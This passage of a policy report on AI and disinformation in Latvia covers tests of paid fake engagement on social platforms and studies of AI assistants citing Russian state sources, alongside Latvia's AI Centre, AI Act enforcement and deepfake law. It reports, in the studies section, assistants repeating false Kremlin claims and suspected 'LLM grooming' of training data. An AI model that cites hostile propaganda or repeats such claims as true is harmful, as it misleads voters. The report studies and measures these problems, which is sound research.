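| X | 82 | 43.4 | 61.9 |
| YouTube | 55 | 56.2 | 78.7 |
| Bluesky | 55 | 100 | not tested |
| Facebook | 39 | 79.4 | 93.5 |
| Instagram | 22 | 84.0 | 98.6 |
| TikTok | 4 | 68.1 or 83.1 | 99.9 |

The team's headline result is that platforms removed 50.4% of the accounts on average, compared with 13% in 2024. The 50.4% is the unweighted mean of the seven percentages:

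(96 + 82 + 55 + 55 + 39 + 22 + 4) / 7 = 50.4

Each platform counts equally, however many of the accounts it hosted, so the figure does not mean that half of the 30,011 accounts disappeared.

The 13% is probably a mistake. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, 2024) gave the average for that year as 15% across six platforms. Dividing the same total by seven gives 13%, and the average for 2022 shrank in the same way, from 16% to 14%. The 2024 test also gave the platforms four weeks to remove accounts, a week less than in 2025.

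Much of the improvement comes from VKontakte, which had removed only 2% of the accounts in 2024. Without VKontakte and the newcomer Bluesky, the average share removed still more than doubled, from about 18% to 40%.

Removing an account often leaves its likes and comments in place. VKontakte deleted nearly all the accounts, but 70% of the engagement stayed online. On Bluesky, all of the engagement stayed online. Other users see the engagement, so the last two columns of the table better show how well a platform protects them. Across the six platforms in both tests, the average share still online fell from 89% to 67%, or to 69% using the higher figure for TikTok.

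Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give two figures for TikTok, 83.13% in the text and 68.13% in a table. The text groups TikTok with Instagram as a weak performer, which fits the higher figure. They also give €252 as the price of two different purchases. In the main text it is the price of the engagement on the 126 posts, but in the summary it is the price of a separate experiment with paid adverts, whose two parts cost €130 and €121. The comment totals for the two purchases are also nearly the same, 17,553 and 17,442, so one may include the other. According to the summary, X removed about half of the fake accounts and interactions, but the detailed results are 82% and 57%. These discrepancies don't change the overall picture, but they make any calculation of cost per fake like unreliable.

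Other results also point to better defences. Sellers delivered 76.5% of the engagement within 72 hours, compared with about 96% in 2024. The team takes slow delivery as a sign that a platform is resisting. In the advert experiment, TikTok let through none of the fake comments the team bought and Facebook let through less than 1%, but Instagram showed more than three times as many as the team had paid for.

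User complaints achieved little. Five days after the team reported a sample of the fake accounts, Facebook had removed nearly a quarter, X 2.5% and VKontakte 2%. TikTok was the only company to discuss the findings. It removed the fake activity from the posts the team had shown it, but not from other posts.

The business is small but steady. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit could reliably trace four of the team's ten cryptocurrency payments. One seller, apparently based in Russia, had received about $265,000 since September 2023.

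The test measures removal and can't show whether fake engagement persuades anyone, because the posts were non-political and had hardly any real readers. The team also looked at what else the accounts were promoting, to find out what other customers buy. Most of it was cryptocurrency scams and advertising, but some accounts on Facebook, X, YouTube and TikTok also spread praise of China's armed forces, which was new. The team gives examples without comparable counts, so the size of this trend is unknown.

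### AI-written posts and more human-like bots

The team made some posts by hand and others with AI, and bought the same amount of fake engagement for both kinds. The engagement arrived faster for the AI posts on X and Instagram, and faster for the handmade ones on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues suggest that the latter three platforms may be better at catching AI-generated manipulation. This inference is weak because an even split of 126 posts would leave only nine of each kind per platform, and delivery also depends on how fast the sellers work.

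For the same report, Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts, compared bots from 2018–2023 with those from 2024–2025. The older bots mostly followed and promoted each other, while the newer ones use AI to write comments that fit the conversation under posts by journalists and influencers, where real people are already reading. If this is right, counting likes from cheap bots misses the more worrying activity.

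Cyabra's main example is the Russian drone incursion into Poland in September 2025. StratCom COE director Jānis Sārts said a large campaign to blame Ukraine began four hours after the drones arrived, according to Daily Baltic's *Latvia-built AI society helps NATO train against hybrid threats* (2026). Cyabra analysed 3,622 profiles that discussed the incursion and classified 22% as inauthentic. The inauthentic profiles shifted blame away from Russia, played down the incident and attacked Poland's leaders.

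That estimate is much less certain than the results of the platform test, in which the researchers knew the accounts were fake because they had paid for them. The 22% rests on Cyabra's proprietary classifier and a review by Cyabra's own analysts. Cyabra calls 22% far above normal but gives neither the normal level nor an error rate. Even modest errors would matter. If 15% of profiles were fake, a classifier that caught 90% of fake accounts and wrongly flagged 10% of real ones would flag 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 85% = 22%. Cyabra's classifier could also miss the most convincing fakes, so the true share could be higher or lower than 22%.

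Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026), in *Beyond Spam Bots*, examine the same move from simple bots to disinformation run with AI.

### What AI assistants cite in Latvian, Russian and English

In November 2026 the centre published *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), its first large study of AI assistants in a Latvian election. The researchers collected 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search service and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. According to *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), an article on Propastop, an Estonian blog about propaganda, they asked the assistants 54 questions in Latvian, Russian and English over ten weeks, before and after the parliamentary election of 3 October. The questions covered voting procedure, parties, candidates, history, minority rights and security. Each assistant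 answered each question about 28 times in each language on average, which is enough to smooth out the randomness of single answers.

The researchers counted an answer if it cited at least one source that a hostile state owns or influences. They also made a stricter count using only state-owned sources.

| Language of the question | Owned or influenced (%) | Owned only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6 | 17.8 |
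| English | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| Latvian | 4.0 | 1.4 |

The stricter count, which includes only state-owned sources, is easier to defend because influence is a matter of judgement. The assistants' most-cited source was bb.lv, a Russian-language news site in Latvia that the researchers consider to follow Kremlin narratives. It also publishes ordinary news, such as official population figures, so a link to it is not always a link to propaganda. The gap between languages appears in both counts. Russian answers were nearly 13 times as likely as Latvian ones to cite a state-owned source, and nearly nine times as likely to cite a source that meets the broader definition.

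The Latvian answers were the cleanest, even though a shortage of Latvian text could have pushed assistants towards bad sources. This may be because hostile states publish little in Latvian.

Gemini cited hostile-state sources in 57.5% of its Russian answers, Claude in 41.4%, Google's AI Overviews in 20% and OpenAI's search in 16.8%. Google runs both Gemini and AI Overviews, so the supply of Russian text online can't fully explain the differences, and source selection must matter too.

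Part of the difference between the assistants could come from how many links their answers include. If each link independently had a 1 in 20 chance of being hostile, an answer with five links would include at least one hostile source 23% of the time, and an answer with 15 links would do so 54% of the time. Ranking the assistants by the share of all their links that are hostile would be fairer.

In Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), Latvian journalists put four questions containing Kremlin messages to five chatbots, and Gemini did best. Twenty answers are too few for a reliable ranking, and rankings also change when companies change their products. Shortly before the 2026 election, Claude almost completely stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti, two Russian state outlets, possibly because Anthropic had changed its search or filtering.

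Hostile sources appeared most often in answers about history, language policy and minority rights. Up to 80% of answers about whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers cited one. Answers to checkable questions were still mostly accurate. Claude, for instance, described Latvia's electoral system using material from Russia's Central Election Commission, although Latvian official sources have the same information. Any harm would come from the credibility that a citation gives such a source. Only 5.4% of the answers that cited the most-used hostile state media made clear what those outlets were.

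The researchers ran a similar study of Sweden's 2026 parliamentary election, with 13,476 AI answers in five languages. Hostile-state sources appeared in 20.9% of the answers in Russian, 0.1% of those in Swedish and under 1% of those in Arabic and Somali. This is good evidence that the problem is specific to Russian rather than common to minority languages in general. The figure for Russian was higher in Latvia, which fits the researchers' view that local Russian-language media add to the problem there.

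The share of answers with hostile sources did not rise before the Latvian vote, although Claude's sudden change could have hidden a rise elsewhere. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the differences come mainly from how assistants retrieve pages, and that coordinated interference played little part. In Daily Baltic's *Sārts says AI is making Russian influence operations more complex* (2026), Sārts says that Russia now concentrates on larger allies than Latvia.

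The study has no data on what Latvia's Russian speakers ask AI assistants or how many of them click the links, so it can't show any effect on the election.

### Grooming or data voids

*LLM grooming, measured* found rather little grooming. The Pravda network, the main suspected source, accounted for 1% of the hostile citations. Assistants much more often cited Russia's foreign ministry, Sputnik and state foundations, which operate openly and publish for human readers. The study did not fully investigate training data, so it leaves open whether the network has affected what models learn.

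Alyukov and colleagues had also found few links to the Pravda network, and blamed data voids for those that did appear. The Latvian results don't fit that explanation well, because hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. But the studies count different things:

| Study | Questions | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | False claims, in English | Links to the Pravda network | 8% |
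| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvian election, in Russian | Links to any hostile-state source | 34.6% |

Both can be right, because the Pravda network's sites are obscure and may appear only when a search finds nothing better, while Sputnik and the foreign ministry run large, long-established sites that can compete with reliable sources even on popular subjects. Alyukov and colleagues also had little basis for comparing obscure topics with familiar ones, since only three of their 13 prompts concerned widely debunked claims.

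A data void can also exist in only one language. Latvia's language policy is well documented in Latvian and English, but there may be few reliable pages about it in Russian. Counting the reliable pages in each language for each of the 54 questions would show whether this explains the gap.

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), provides the strongest recent evidence that data voids are dangerous. GDI commissioned a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. Each model gave 128 answers about false or contested claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of those answers (about a fifth of its total), and Mistral in 48% (about a third of its total).

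One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact. GDI shows that models handle data voids badly, but it didn't run the same test on well-covered subjects, so its 70% figure doesn't measure how much of the problem data voids cause.

Chatbots have had mixed results in tests on well-known subjects. ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages, not including Russian. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources that ISD attributed to the Russian state, about twice the rate for English in the Latvian study. Questions slanted in Russia's favour drew more of these citations, so wording affects the answers as well as language. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026),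 reporters working with NewsGuard asked 30 questions based on recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia, and judged that the chatbots did surprisingly well. The two findings are compatible, because a chatbot can reject a false story and still cite a Russian state website.

The two explanations call for different remedies. More reliable pages would help fill a data void, but they would do less where such pages already exist and the assistant picks Sputnik anyway. In that case, the company has to change how the assistant selects sources, or at least label them, as the StratCom COE researchers recommend. When GDI tried a list of 191 blocked sites on Claude, the number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 out of 34 to one, but the models' agreement with the false claims did not clearly change.

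### The SYNESIS 2026 exercise

In October 2026, StratCom COE brought teams from 13 countries to Riga for SYNESIS 2026, an exercise in which they used a Latvian-built AI simulation of a society to practise preventing panic and keeping the public's trust, Daily Baltic reported. Ukraine's team came first, according to 24 Канал's *Украина одержала победу на учениях НАТО по стратегическим коммуникациям* (2026).

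## What the Latvian government has built and how the EU AI Act applies

Latvia's government first set out a policy on AI in February 2020, in the report *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence Solutions*. According to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, the Latvian report had six aims: better skills, wider use of AI, more cooperation, a legal and ethical framework, better data and better infrastructure. The Cabinet put the Ministry of Smart Administration and Regional Development (VARAM) in charge and told every ministry to consider AI in its plans and budgets. It also noted a European target for Latvia to reach €25 million a year in public AI investment by 2029.

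Five years later, the State Audit Office of Latvia found in *Introduction and use of Artificial Intelligence in Latvia* (2025) that little of this had happened. Only the welfare and health sectors had specific plans for AI. VARAM was supposed to add AI to the e-index, a regular assessment of how far public bodies have digitalised, but nobody has carried out that assessment since 2022. Public bodies have no common way to record what they spend on AI, so nobody can tell how far Latvia is from the €25 million. The auditors concluded that the country had no AI strategy that specified results, deadlines, responsible bodies and funding. The OECD calls the 2020 report a strategy, but notes that nobody has formally reviewed it and that the Latvian authorities consider it outdated.

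The auditors also surveyed 119 state institutions. Of the 83 that replied, 17% were actively using AI, 22% planned to and 55% had no clear plan. Seven of the institutions using AI (41%) said it had raised their productivity, and eight had not yet checked. The true share of institutions using AI is probably lower than 17%, because those that don't use it had less reason to reply. The review was quick and relied mainly on VARAM and the survey, and the auditors made no recommendations.

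### The AI Centre and its powers

By then the government had decided to create a new body. In November 2024 ministers, university rectors, telecommunications companies and the director of StratCom COE met to discuss it, according to the President of Latvia (2024). The Saeima, Latvia's parliament, adopted the Artificial Intelligence Centre Law on 6 March 2025.

Under the Saeima's *Artificial Intelligence Centre Law*, the AI Centre is a foundation, not a state agency. Three ministries, an industry association and the universities' association founded it (Saeima, 2025). Latvia's Ministry of Smart Administration and Regional Development (2025) chose this form so that the Centre could bring in outside experts and private money without adding posts to the civil service. The Centre can take state funding, foreign grants and donations, and earn income as long as it doesn't seek a profit.

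The Centre's tasks include advising public bodies and companies, assessing security risks, preparing data for training AI and promoting Latvian in AI systems. A supervisory board of nine appoints the director. VARAM, the Ministry of Economics and the Ministry of Defence each have one seat, and companies and universities nominate the other six members. The State Digital Development Agency provides the secretariat.

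One of the first board members was Andrejs Vasiļjevs, a co-founder of Tilde, which could benefit from new Latvian training data and public language technology projects. That potential benefit is a bigger concern than pay, although the ministry argues that board members are impartial because they are unpaid. The law sets no rule on board members' conflicts of interest, but the Centre's statutes could set one.

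The Centre can run a testing environment, often called a sandbox, in which some laws don't apply. A developer submits a project, and the Centre collects recommendations and objections from the responsible authorities. It then issues a formal decision that states which requirements the developer may ignore and for how long. A court can review the decision. Tests must not endanger people's health, the environment, the economy or national security. The Centre can waive only Latvian rules, because a national law can't suspend EU regulations such as the AI Act.

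The law bars companies under sanctions, companies with a criminal penalty in the past five years, and companies in which Russia, Belarus or their citizens have a decisive influence.

The Centre may also obtain personal data from state databases for these tests. Developers can use only the data they need, must not pass it on and must normally delete it afterwards. They have to remove or replace names and other identifiers only "if it is possible" and if doing so does not interfere with the purpose of the AI system. This safeguard is weak because a developer can often argue that full records would make a better system.

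### A slow start

The Centre opened with a ceremony on 2 April 2025. On 22 July President Edgars Rinkēvičs told the minister then in charge, Raimonds Čudars, that its practical launch was too slow and made a poor impression on potential partners, according to The Baltic Times' *Launch of practical operation of the Artificial Intelligence Centre is too slow* (2025). Čudars's adviser Sabine Spurke replied that a director was being selected, and that the Centre would set its goals and deadlines once it had one.

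Rinkēvičs turned out to be right. The Centre's first director, Natalia Chernetska, left after a short time, and Guna Pūce took over around January 2026. In February, Pūce was still effectively the only one of four planned employees, according to BB.LV's *Something went wrong with the artificial intelligence center* (2026). Oļegs Burovs, who chaired the Saeima committee on public administration, said parliament should consider closing the Centre if it had no concrete results within months. Pūce answered that she could also rely on the board and the secretariat, and that companies were already bringing ideas for the sandbox.

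The government partly caused the delay. The Centre couldn't create posts until it had a legal framework for its work, which took its first six months. The Cabinet was also supposed to issue the sandbox rules by 31 May 2025. What appear to be those rules were still a draft when senior civil servants discussed them in December, according to BB.LV's *Keeping it in mind* (2025). The draft provided no money for 2026, €727,035 for 2027 and €410,920 for 2028. For 2026, the Ministry of Defence sought permission to give the Centre up to €230,000 from the ministry's own budget, according to BB.LV's *The Ministry of Defense is ready to allocate a whole million* (2025).

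The Centre continued to operate after Burovs's warning, and Pūce was still its head in June, when she visited Copenhagen to see how Denmark uses AI in public administration, according to *Head of Latvia's AI centre explores Denmark's experience in integrating Artificial Intelligence* (Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). When she met Rinkēvičs on 3 August, he wanted the sandbox to grow from supporting individual projects into a widely used platform, according to the President of Latvia (2026). The sandbox therefore seems to have started work by then, but it is unclear how many projects it has taken or which laws it has waived for them.

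### Who enforces the AI Act in Latvia

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as predicting from a personality profile alone whether someone will commit a crime, and sets strict duties for "high-risk" uses, such as assessing evidence in criminal cases. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks.

In February 2025, Latvia's Ministry of Smart Administration and Regional Development (VARAM) presented a plan for enforcing the EU AI Act. VARAM coordinates the work and deals with the European Commission. The Ombudsman protects fundamental rights. The Data State Inspectorate, which already enforces data protection law, watches for banned uses of AI and also covers high-risk systems.

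Thirteen bodies are responsible for market surveillance, which means checking products and services already in use. They include the Data State Inspectorate, the Health Inspectorate, the Consumer Rights Protection Centre, several transport authorities, three security and intelligence services, and the Bank of Latvia, which covers the financial firms it supervises. Using existing inspectors makes sense in a small country because they know their own industries, but each body will need someone who understands AI. The government expected the Act to cost about €1 million a year to implement.

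| Rules | When they apply | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Since 2 February 2025 | Data State Inspectorate |
| General-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025; Commission fines possible since 2 August 2026 | European Commission |
| High-risk systems | Mostly due on 2 August 2026 under the original Act | Latvian market surveillance authorities |

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying most of the high-risk duties until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. In July 2026 the Blavatnik School of Government's *Latvia* (2026), an Oxford guide to AI in criminal justice, still described the high-risk duties as yet to come. A delay would give Latvia's inspectors more time to prepare for the largest part of their work.

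They may need it, because the February 2025 plan can't by itself give inspectors the power to fine companies. VARAM said that Latvia would have to change several laws. The Blavatnik School's guide still relies on the 2025 plan to explain who does what, and mentions no law that puts it into effect. The guide lists a "Law on the Development of AI", but this is probably an earlier title of the law that created the AI Centre, since the OECD uses that name for it. Latvia therefore seems to have lacked a full enforcement law in mid-2026, although a guide to criminal justice might not mention one. The gap matters most for the banned uses, since those rules have applied for almost two years.

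The minister responsible has also changed repeatedly. Inga Bērziņa presented the enforcement plan and opened the AI Centre, but Čudars had replaced her by July 2025. The government fell in May 2026, and Andris Kulbergs became prime minister and won the 3 October election, according to the European Forum for Democracy and Solidarity's *Elections on the frontline of hybrid war* (2026).

The portfolio now probably belongs to Edgars Tavars, chair of the board of the Latvian Green Party. Kulbergs proposed him as minister for smart administration and regional development on 17 November, though nominations could still change at that point (Daily Baltic, *Kulbergs presents proposed cabinet and government declaration*, 2026). The Saeima approved the government the same day (nra.lv, *Latvijā apstiprināta jauna valdība*, 2026). The coalition also plans to reorganise the ministries in three stages (Daily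 Baltic, *Kulbergs coalition plans ministry reforms and a development fund*, 2026), so responsibility for AI could move again.

### What the AI Act requires of TildeOpen

The Commission uses training compute, the number of calculations needed to train a model, as a rough guide to which rules apply. Training TildeOpen took about 3.7 × 10²³ calculations, by the rule of thumb used earlier.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. TildeOpen meets both criteria. Compute is only an indication, and a large model that can do nothing but transcribe speech would not qualify. But TildeOpen can continue text on any subject, so it almost certainly qualifies as general-purpose.

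The AI Act has stricter rules for models that could pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Training TildeOpen took about 1/27 of that. A model of the same size would reach the threshold if trained on some 54 trillion tokens. Tilde therefore doesn't have to carry out the risk assessments and incident reporting that the Act requires from developers of systemic-risk models.

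The Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. It waives the first two duties for models under a free and open licence whose parameters, design and instructions for use are public. TildeOpen appears to qualify. The waiver doesn't cover closed models, so Tilde may have to meet both duties for the tuned versions in its commercial products. Tilde released TildeOpen in September 2025, a month too late to get the extra two years to comply that the Act gives older models.

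The copyright duty is the hardest of these for Tilde to meet. EU law lets developers copy text from the open web for data mining unless the owner has opted out in machine-readable form, and the AI Act requires a policy for respecting such opt-outs. Tilde uses web collections compiled by other groups, which decided which opt-outs to respect when they copied the pages, and publishers may have opted out since. Tilde can choose collections whose makers respected opt-outs and remove sites that object, but it can't easily check billions of pages afterwards. The paper by Bergmanis and colleagues already describes the main sources, which should make the public summary easier to write.

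Outside developers who tune TildeOpen take on few duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. The instruction-tuned version by martinsu used 160 million tokens, or 0.008% of the 2 trillion used to train TildeOpen.

The Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU, because one model can end up in thousands of products across all member states and 27 national regulators could reach different conclusions about it. Latvian authorities supervise what people build with the model. If a bank in Riga used TildeOpen to decide who gets a loan, the Commission would supervise the model and the Bank of Latvia would supervise the lending system.

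### The AI Factory Antenna

Tilde had to win a competition to use the LUMI supercomputer. The AI Factory Antenna should give other Latvian organisations more regular access to such computers. An antenna is a national support centre linked to an "AI factory", a European supercomputing site with services for AI developers. Latvia's antenna will be part of the LUMI AI Factory, which also involves Finland, Estonia, Poland, the Czech Republic, Denmark and Norway.

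The project runs from 2026 to 2028 and has a planned budget of €8.4 million. Latvia's Ministry of Education and Science is contributing €3.98 million of this. According to the ministry's *Latvia will Expand the Possibilities of Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Cabinet agreed in June 2025 to share the cost, before Latvia entered the European competition. Riga Technical University leads the project. Its partners include the University of Latvia, the AI Centre and the Culture Information Systems Centre, which runs Hugo.lv.

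Čudars promised public bodies "several million AI training hours". If he meant GPU hours, that is more than the 1.5 million Tilde used for TildeOpen, and most public bodies would not know how to use nearly that many. The budget averages €2.8 million a year, which is about twelve times what the Ministry of Defence offered the AI Centre for 2026 but a ninth of the old €25 million target.

### The law on election deepfakes

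In 2024 the Saeima made some political deepfakes a crime. A deepfake is a realistic fake image, recording or video, usually made with AI. Article 90.1 of the Criminal Law prohibits deliberately making or spreading a deepfake with knowingly false content to discredit a party or candidate. It applies to parliamentary, local and European elections, but only during the campaign period and on election day. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. Article 90.2 applies the same penalties to deepfakes of candidates for high offices that the Saeima fills.

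Changes to the campaign law, in force since 7 November 2024, deal with less serious cases. Anyone who pays for campaign material showing an AI-generated person or an invented event created with AI must label it. The law also bans automated fake or anonymous accounts in campaigns, and the Corruption Prevention and Combating Bureau can order the removal of AI-generated material.

The criminal offence is narrow. A fake video of an official announcing the wrong voting hours could keep people from voting, but it would fall outside Article 90.1 because it discredits no party or candidate. The offence also does not cover the AI assistants' citations that StratCom COE studied. A propagandist in Russia is unlikely to appear in a Latvian court.

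The AI Centre has had to give opinions on suspected deepfakes since 1 June 2026, so the October election was its first real test. These opinions aren't legally binding, and a team of four would struggle if many cases arrived in the last days of a campaign. The Blavatnik School's guide describes the offences and mentions no prosecutions, but it predates the election. There seems to be no publicly known conviction yet.

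### Whether public bodies are too cautious

Signe Bāliņa, president of the Latvian Information and Communications Technology Association (LIKTA), says that public bodies are conservative and use very little AI. In BB.LV's *2026 should be a turning point for the implementation of AI*, she called for much wider use to make the state more efficient. Bāliņa also sits on the AI Centre's board, and LIKTA's members sell the kind of software she wants the state to buy. The auditors' survey also found that few institutions use AI, but it gives little evidence that wider use would save money.

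Her description fits the courts and prosecutors less well. By the end of 2025, a tool with AI elements had removed personal details from 411,005 court decisions, according to the Blavatnik School. Criminal procedure law now makes machine translation the default for documents that contain no testimony, and a human translates them only if the official in charge of the case decides it is necessary. Prosecutors are developing a language model that would recommend sentences for minor offences such as drunk driving. They will not be allowed to rely on its output alone.

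Public bodies have been slower to manage the risks. In the auditors' survey, 69% of institutions had no guidelines for using AI, and 40% had no process for assessing its risks. Staff can use a chatbot before their institution adopts a plan, so even the institutions that Bāliņa considers too cautious need rules on what employees may type into one.
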